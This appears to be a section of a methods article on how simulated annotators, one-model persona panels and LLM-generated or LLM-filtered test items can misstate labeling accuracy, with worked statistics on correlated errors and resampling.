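The third annotator's estimate is off by 0.43, only slightly more than the 0.38 from random errors. Yang and Wang chose the error rates, so the simulation shows what can happen but not how often. Random errors are also easier to correct if they are equally common in both groups.

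Errors that average zero can also bias a comparison between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives the size of the bias when a model's labels are slightly too high for one group and too low by the same amount for another. If a model overstates donations by $1 for one party's supporters and understates them by $1 for the other's, its average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the parties is wrong by $2.

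Camuffo and colleagues argue that combining labels from several prompts and models leaves errors small enough for standard corrections to handle. But if the models share errors that correlate with the variable of interest, the estimate stays biased no matter how many items they label. Camuffo and colleagues also recommend that experts label 5% to 10% of the items.

Yang and Wang found large differences in real studies as well. They had eight models regrade pupils' essays from a trial of a reading program. Human grades gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' grades gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35, so even the average of all eight estimates would have been lower than the human one. The grades from gpt-oss-120b correlated best with the human grades, but they did not give the closest estimate of the effect. In a study of Russian television news, human labels showed that reports credited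 officials with good economic news more often than they blamed them for bad news. Labels from two of the eight models reversed that finding.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this problem in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They used 18 models, none newer than GPT-4o and Qwen3, on 37 labeling tasks from social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. They counted a conclusion as wrong if a significant difference appeared, disappeared or changed direction when model labels replaced the reference labels. The error rate, averaged over hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the reference labels, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for small ones.

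Some of these errors reflect the strict cutoff for significance. A p-value that rises from 0.04 to 0.06 changes the conclusion even if the estimate barely moves, and error rates approached 70% near the cutoff. On the other hand, the researchers removed items that human annotators disagreed on, which may have made the labeling easier than usual.

Choosing a model after seeing the results makes the problem much worse. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the reference labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. The rate of false findings was about 10% using only 100 human labels, and 30% to 40% when Baumann and colleagues mixed human and model labels without correction. Part of that advantage comes from the small sample, which rarely shows any significant difference. Statistical corrections reduced false findings to the intended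 rate, but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

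## Simulated annotators, one-model panels and synthetic test items

Testing a panel properly requires several annotators, real items and reference labels, but researchers often lack at least one. They can instead simulate the annotators' labels using assumed error rates, prompt one model many times in place of a panel, or have a model write the test items. These substitutes cost less, but they usually make labeling look easier than it is.

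### Annotators drawn from assumed error rates

Simulated panels usually follow the same steps as Kohli's independence prediction, but with assumed rather than measured error rates. For each item, the program draws every annotator's label at random, using only the true label and that annotator's error rates. This assumes conditional independence, meaning that annotators make the same mistake only by chance. Running the simulation more times makes its estimate more precise but does not remove this assumption.

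Grouping items by difficulty only slightly relaxes the assumption that judges err independently. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which keeps the effect of that difficulty and removes every other link between the judges. The shuffled panels had a mean error correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.391 for the real panel. A simulation that accounts for difficulty this way therefore omits most of the correlation, which helps explain why Kohli, assuming independence, predicted 94% accuracy for a panel that was right on 72% of items.

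Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, used simulated annotators to compare ways of combining votes. Each vote stood for a yes-or-no decision about whether a product name on a receipt belongs in a category used to measure consumer prices, such as milk or bread. Each of 1,500 items received three, five or seven votes from a pool of 12 annotators. Five experts were each right 85% to 97% of the time, five mediocre annotators 58% to 72%, and two bad ones 35% to 50%. Over 60 runs, the Dawid-Skene method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote.

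The study collected no real votes, so this result shows only that Dawid-Skene works well when its own assumption holds and some annotators are much better than others. Its lead fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points without the two bad annotators, and grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Annotators on real panels may differ less in accuracy, which would give the method less to exploit. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were right on 64% to 72% of items, and Dawid-Skene beat a majority vote on only one of the four datasets in that study.

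A small change to the simulation shows what independence hides. Suppose that on 10% of items a misleading word, such as "milk" in "milk chocolate", reverses the apparent answer for every annotator. The pattern of votes would be the same as before, because the annotators would follow the apparent answer exactly as often as they used to follow the true one. A method that was right on 80% of items would now be right on

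0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

and one that was right on 87% would be right on 79.6%. The better method's lead shrinks from 7 points to 5.6, and both methods are less accurate than the votes suggest. If only some of the annotators share a mistake, Dawid-Skene can lose its lead altogether.

The simulation gives stronger evidence about a weighting rule that a working price-coding system had used. Every annotator started with a weight of 1, which rose by 0.1 for each vote that matched the consensus, up to a maximum of 2, and fell by 0.1 for each vote that didn't. The experts and the mediocre annotators both ended with a median weight of 2, so with three votes per item the weighted vote did no better than a simple majority. The same flaw would appear if the annotators' errors were correlated, because annotators who share mistakes also match the consensus and would reach the maximum too.

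Research on image classifiers gives a reason to expect real labeling errors to follow patterns. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, who estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. Correcting the labels didn't change how the classifiers ranked on the full ImageNet test set. But when Northcutt and colleagues raised the share of mislabeled images by six percentage points and graded the networks against corrected labels, the small ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50. They attribute this to larger networks learning the annotators' systematic mistakes from the training labels and repeating them on new images.

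Random errors could not have this effect, because a network can't predict which new images would have received a random wrong label. A simulation that flips labels at random therefore omits the mistakes that a student model can learn. Khan and Misri also found that random errors did less damage than errors between easily confused labels. An author can build such patterns into a simulation, as Yang and Wang did by letting the rate of missed side effects depend on which drug a patient took.

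### One model in several roles

A one-model panel uses a real model's answers instead of assumed error rates. A researcher might ask the same model to judge a comment as a nurse, a teacher and a retiree, and count the answers as three votes. The prompts differ, but every answer comes from the same weights and training text. Repeating the same prompt adds very little, since Zhang and Martinez found that ten ratings from one open model were worth at most 1.81 independent ones.

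Most of the evidence on role-playing panels comes from survey and market research, where the panels stand in for voters or customers. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) collects results from several such studies. In one, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) compared a model's answers with those of people in the American National Election Studies, a long-running political survey. Among respondents with the same profile, the model's answers varied much less than the people's answers did. When the researchers used each set of answers to estimate how political attitudes depend on characteristics such as age, 48% of the regression coefficients differed significantly between the two sets. Of those, 32% had the opposite sign (about 15% of all coefficients).

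Reduced variation matters for annotation because disagreement is often the only visible sign that an item is difficult. Suppose 60% of retired people find a comment offensive. If a model playing a retired person always gives the most likely answer, ten of its votes will be unanimous. The comment then looks easy to label, although two randomly chosen retired people would disagree about it 48% of the time.

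A panel can also look accurate overall and fail for one group. Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey respondents and asked it to answer as each of them. Its answers correlated with the respondents' answers at 0.90 to 0.94 overall, but at only about 0.02 among political independents in 2020. Party membership probably explains much of the difference, because it makes many political answers easy to predict.

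Adding detail to the roles has not reliably fixed this. Taday Morocho and colleagues (2026) tested personas on more than 70,000 answers from the World Values Survey and found almost no improvement on average. Peng and colleagues (2025) gave models at least 500 of each person's earlier answers, but the correlation between the model's new answers and the person's own was only 0.20.

Such panels sometimes match people well. Across 57 consumer surveys, Maier and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o reached about 90% of the attainable correlation with people's interest in buying products. It did not consistently reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity, and they warned against using it to study subgroups. Newer models also avoid some specific errors of older ones. GPT-3.5's estimate of what people would pay for a projector built into a laptop was about three times the human figure,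 while GPT-4o's was close to it.

Synthetic panels seem to be more accurate on familiar questions than on new ones. Morris and colleagues (2025) found that a synthetic panel came within about four percentage points of people on a polarizing question that pollsters ask often, but was off by 9.8 to 18.2 points on new questions about immigration. The model may have learned the results of published polls, which would help with familiar questions but not new ones. Annotation items are mostly like the new questions, because nobody has published labels for them.

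Tigre and Souto separate two causes of error in synthetic panels. A panel may contain the wrong mix of people, or it may give the wrong answers for the people it contains. Reweighting can correct for too many young city dwellers, but if the model overstates what they would buy, that error remains after reweighting and the researcher needs real answers from them.

Even a correction based on real answers can improve estimates for one group and worsen them for another if it targets only the overall average. In an experiment by Krsteski and colleagues (2025), applying PPI++ to a whole population raised the bias of estimates for women by 58.5% and lowered it for non-Hispanic white respondents by 44.7%. A panel meant to represent several groups therefore needs a validation sample from each.

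### Synthetic text and planted mistakes

A model can write test items to fit chosen labels. The answers are then known in advance, so checking an annotator seems to need no human labels, but the model also tends to write items whose labels are clear.

*Large Language Models Perform on Par with Experts Identifying Mental Health Factors* (Lorge, Joyce and Kormilitzin, 2024) compared GPT-4's labelling of real and synthetic text. Psychiatrists labelled 6,500 sentences from Reddit posts by people aged 12 to 19, noting symptoms, conditions, traumas and other factors. GPT-4 labelled the same sentences, then wrote and labelled 500 of its own. It identified the specific factor correctly 48% of the time in the Reddit sentences and 72% in its own.

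Lorge and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater complexity of real posts, though GPT-4 might have had an unfair advantage on its own sentences because it labelled them while writing them. Two other results support their explanation. GPT-3.5 did almost as badly on its own sentences (42%) as on real ones (39%), so writing a text doesn't guarantee labelling it well. The psychiatrists also seem to have found GPT-4's sentences easier than real posts, since GPT-4's 72% only matched their agreement on its sentences, while its accuracy on real posts was well above their agreement on those. The synthetic posts also covered fewer factors, in different proportions. Eating disorders were the second most common condition in them but only the eighth in real posts.

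Synthetic mistakes can also be too tidy. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write faulty programs like those beginners write. Two experts examined 401 faulty programs, about half by students and half by Claude Sonnet 4, without knowing which were which. They took 83.7% of the model's programs for student work and rated its mistakes as more plausible than the students' (4.27 out of 5, compared with 3.78).

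The types of mistake were nonetheless quite different:

| Type of mistake | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong condition, such as a faulty "if" test | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary error, such as stopping one step early | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Other, including several faults at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

The programs are this tidy at least partly because the prompt asked for exactly one logical error in each. The plausibility scale also rewarded mistakes that looked like a single recognizable misconception. Keramati and colleagues' conclusion that experts can't tell models' errors from students' holds only for programs judged one at a time. An automatic grader tested on these programs would rarely face the muddled attempts that make up more than a quarter of real ones. The problem is worse on the exercises that students struggled with most, where the models' mistakes resembled theirs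 less.

Items generated by a program have the same weakness, since they are only as hard as the program's rules make them. Beskorovainyi tested classifiers on synthetic product names, some with random misspellings. Without the misspellings, every classifier got a perfect score. The generator also put a word for the product's grade in most names that belonged to a category and in no others, so the classifiers could use that word as a shortcut. Beskorovainyi contrasts such scores with a 2024 French study in which a model was right on 97.4% of its prepared test data but correctly coded only 41.4% of spending on new, unlabelled products. The two percentages measure different things, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

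Planted failures can make a judge look better than it is at telling good systems from slightly worse ones. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested judges of customer-service agents against a mostly automatic check of whether each agent had completed the customer's task. When they damaged one agent, for example by cutting its conversations short, the judges separated the broken versions from the working ones perfectly. Among 25 real agent configurations, the main judge preferred the worse of two agents less than 1% of the time when their success rates were far apart, but 31% of the time (95% interval 12% to 50%) when the rates differed by less than ten percentage points.

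Some of those disagreements may come from noise in the success rates, since the true order of two nearly equal agents is uncertain. But the comparisons companies need help with are usually close. Among the better half of the agents, 55% of all pairs were this close. A test with planted failures would not have revealed any of this difficulty.

### Letting models check the test items

Generated items can have wrong labels, so researchers often use models to filter them. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) told agents to behave well, moderately or badly on a criterion such as friendliness, then paired the resulting conversations. Two small models each discarded the pairs in which it preferred the conversation meant to be worse. In a sample of 150 pairs, a majority of three people agreed with the intended label 73% of the time. Among the 104 pairs that passed both filters, the majority agreed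 with it 85% of the time.

The filters clearly improved the labels, but they also removed good pairs. Judging from the percentages, people accepted the intended label for 22 of the 46 discarded pairs and rejected it for the other 24. People's confidence in their answers rose by only 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 2, so the filtering did not leave only pairs that people found easy. The remaining pairs may still be easier for models, because models selected them.

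Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested that possibility in November. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one of which is labeled acceptable. A language model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Tang and Qu used 348 English pairs from the BLiMP benchmark, each judged by about 20 people. They counted a pair as bad if no more than half of those people chose the sentence labeled acceptable, and 19 pairs met this criterion. Three models then chose the more natural sentence in each pair, and a choice against the label flagged the pair as bad.

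To compare these models with people, the researchers repeatedly set some of the human judges aside as validators and used the rest to decide which pairs were bad:

| Validator | Agreement with the majority of the other people | Bad pairs caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 9% | 36% |
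| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 20% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 17% | 21% |
| Majority of the three models | 94.9% | 11% | 29% |

The models agreed with people more often than five-person panels did, but they missed at least 80% of the bad pairs. Approving every pair would have given about 94.5% agreement (329 of 348). Adding the other two models' votes didn't improve on Claude's alone, because when one model misjudged a pair, at least one other usually did too.

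The English results are imprecise because they rest on only 19 bad pairs. The models did better on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where they caught 38% to 46% of the 112 bad ones, compared with 50% for one person. Asking the models to rate each sentence separately raised the share they caught on both datasets, but they also flagged many more good pairs. People may reject a pair's label because of their dialect or because both sentences are acceptable, so a bad pair isn't necessarily a mistake by the benchmark's creators.

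The good pairs that the models flagged were unusually hard for other language models. Tang and Qu tested ten open models with up to 9 billion parameters on the pairs whose labels people supported. The open models were 18.9 points less accurate on the pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged than on the rest. Removing every flagged pair raised their scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs left them unchanged. In one French pair, 11 of 12 speakers preferred "matériaux" to "médiums" as the word for an artist's materials. All the validator models flagged that pair, and eight of the ten open models preferred "médiums".

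Pairs that people flag are also hard for models, so general difficulty accounts for part of the gap. The gap was 13.7 points for pairs flagged by a single person and 21.7 for pairs flagged by a majority of three. But the pairs that models flagged when choosing between the two sentences were harder still, with a gap of 27 to 32 points. The likely reason is that the validators and the open models learned from similar text, although the study can't prove this. Tang and Qu repeated the study on Dutch sentences, with methods fixed in advance. There, the gap for Gemini's ratings was 13.4 points, and removing the flagged pairs raised scores by 1.6 points more than removing random pairs did.

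Filtering hardly changed the ranking of the ten models, so a filtered benchmark can still show which models are better, but it is less useful for measuring how well they know the language. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them. They also recommend reporting what share of the bad pairs a validator catches, which requires some human labels.

### When independence exaggerates the problem

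Assuming independent errors can make a test look easier, but when the same wrong reference labels affect every model, the assumption can also make a ranking look less trustworthy than it is.

*BigO(Bench)* tests whether models can work out how a program's running time or memory use grows with the size of its input. Its reference labels come from an automatic measurement, which matched human labels on 84% of a sample for time and 82% for memory. Even with a 16% error rate in the time labels, a difference of a few points between two models can still be meaningful, because both are scored on the same questions against the same labels, so much of the error cancels when we compare their scores.

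Suppose that two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and give different answers to 100 of them. Each reference label has a 15% chance of being wrong. On the 900 questions where the models agree, a wrong label changes both models' marks in the same direction and leaves the gap between them alone. On each of the other 100, it takes a point from one model and gives it to the other, which moves the gap by two. The standard deviation of the gap is therefore

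2 × √(100 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 7.1 questions, or 0.7 percentage points

Now suppose that a simulation draws the wrong labels separately for each model. Any of the 2,000 marks can change on its own, so the standard deviation is

√(2,000 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 16.0 questions, or 1.6 percentage points

The simulation overstated the noise by a factor of 2.2. Chambon and colleagues measured the same effect in 400 runs, corrupting 15% of their labels each time. With random errors in the running-time labels, the standard deviation of the gap between two models was 0.57 points when the models shared the errors and 1.52 when they did not. Across three types of error in the time and memory labels, assuming independence overstated the noise by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

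The errors cancel only if they don't favor one model's mistakes. In one test, Chambon and colleagues changed memory labels to the next more efficient category. Llama 4 Scout's score rose by 5.0% relative to its original score, while the other 11 models' scores fell by up to 6.7%. When Scout was wrong, its answer was exactly one category too efficient 60% of the time, so many of its mistakes matched the changed labels. Nine of the 66 pairs of models changed places in the ranking, compared with at most three in any of the study's other tests.

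Assuming that annotators' errors are independent overstates a panel's accuracy, because voting doesn't remove shared mistakes. It also often overstates the uncertainty in a comparison between two models on the same items. Anyone designing a simulation has to decide which annotators share which errors before choosing how to sample them.

### Building and checking a simulation

Anyone who has real votes can avoid most of these assumptions by resampling those votes. The data go in a table where each row holds one item's reference label and every judge's label. A program then builds each simulated sample by drawing whole rows at random with replacement, which preserves any mistakes the judges share. Drawing each judge's labels separately would bring back the assumption that their errors are independent.

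Kohli resampled the 1,000 MNLI items in this way 10,000 times and obtained a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31 for the effective number of votes. Leaving out judges' columns simulates smaller panels. The effective number averaged 1.96 across all possible groups of five of the nine judges, so adding the other four raised it by only 0.22 on average.

Resampling can't produce a new judge or a new kind of item, so Kohli's interval applies only to those nine judges on similar items. When testing a method that learns from the votes, resampling before splitting the data can also put copies of the same row in both the training and test sets. Setting the test rows aside before resampling avoids this.

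Simulating a larger panel than the one available requires a model of how judges err together. The beta-binomial model, which Zhang and Martinez used for repeated ratings, can also describe a panel if its two parameters are the judges' average accuracy and their error correlation. Ising models and CARE describe dependence in more detail. *JABER* (2026) jointly estimates whether an item's current label is correct and whether the judges share a lasting bias, and updates both estimates as new judgments arrive. Agreement between judges can then count as evidence of a shared bias as well as of a correct label.

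Whatever the model, its author should compare it with features of the real votes that were not used to fit it. The number of items that every judge gets wrong is a good choice because it is sensitive to the kind of dependence. The table applies this check to Kohli's MNLI panel. The independent simulation uses each judge's own error rate. The other two use the panel's average accuracy of 67.5% and its correlation of 0.391, and differ only in whether the correlation comes from occasional copying or from varying difficulty:

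| | Items all nine get right, per 1,000 | Items all nine get wrong, per 1,000 | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 29 | 0.04 | 87% |
| Occasional copying | 282 | 127 | 79% |
| Beta-binomial model | 288 | 47 | 71% |
| **Kohli's panel** | **290** | **51** | **72%** |

The independence model is far off on both the number of items that everyone gets right and the number that everyone gets wrong. The copying model accurately predicts how many items everyone gets right, but it predicts more than twice the actual number that everyone gets wrong. The beta-binomial model is close on all the counts. The 95% interval for 51 items in 1,000 is 3.9% to 6.6%, which includes the model's 4.7%. A simulated majority needs five correct votes, but the real panel was sometimes right with four because the wrong votes could split between two labels. The real panel's majority accuracy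 should therefore be slightly higher than the simulated figure.

This is still a mild test, because the average accuracy and the correlation came from the same 1,000 items as the counts. A stricter test would fit the model to half of the items and predict the other half. The beta-binomial model also treats all judges as interchangeable, but correlations between pairs of Kohli's judges varied widely, so the model would be of little use for choosing which judges to combine.

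Unanimous verdicts provide a further check when there are more than two labels. The beta-binomial model predicts whether each vote is right or wrong, but not which wrong label a judge chooses. Kohli's judges were all wrong on 51 items and chose the same wrong label on 29 of them. If a simulation gave every wrong judge the same label, unanimous verdicts would look less reliable than they are. Simulations therefore need to draw wrong labels from the judges' confusion matrices or from rows of real votes.

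Researchers who have no votes yet can collect a small pilot sample before relying on a simulation. If their panel resembles Kohli's, all the judges will be wrong on the same ten or so of 200 real items, while a simulation with independent errors predicts no such items. Researchers should recheck the reference labels for those items, since some labels may be wrong, but three or four confirmed cases would still be enough to reject independence.
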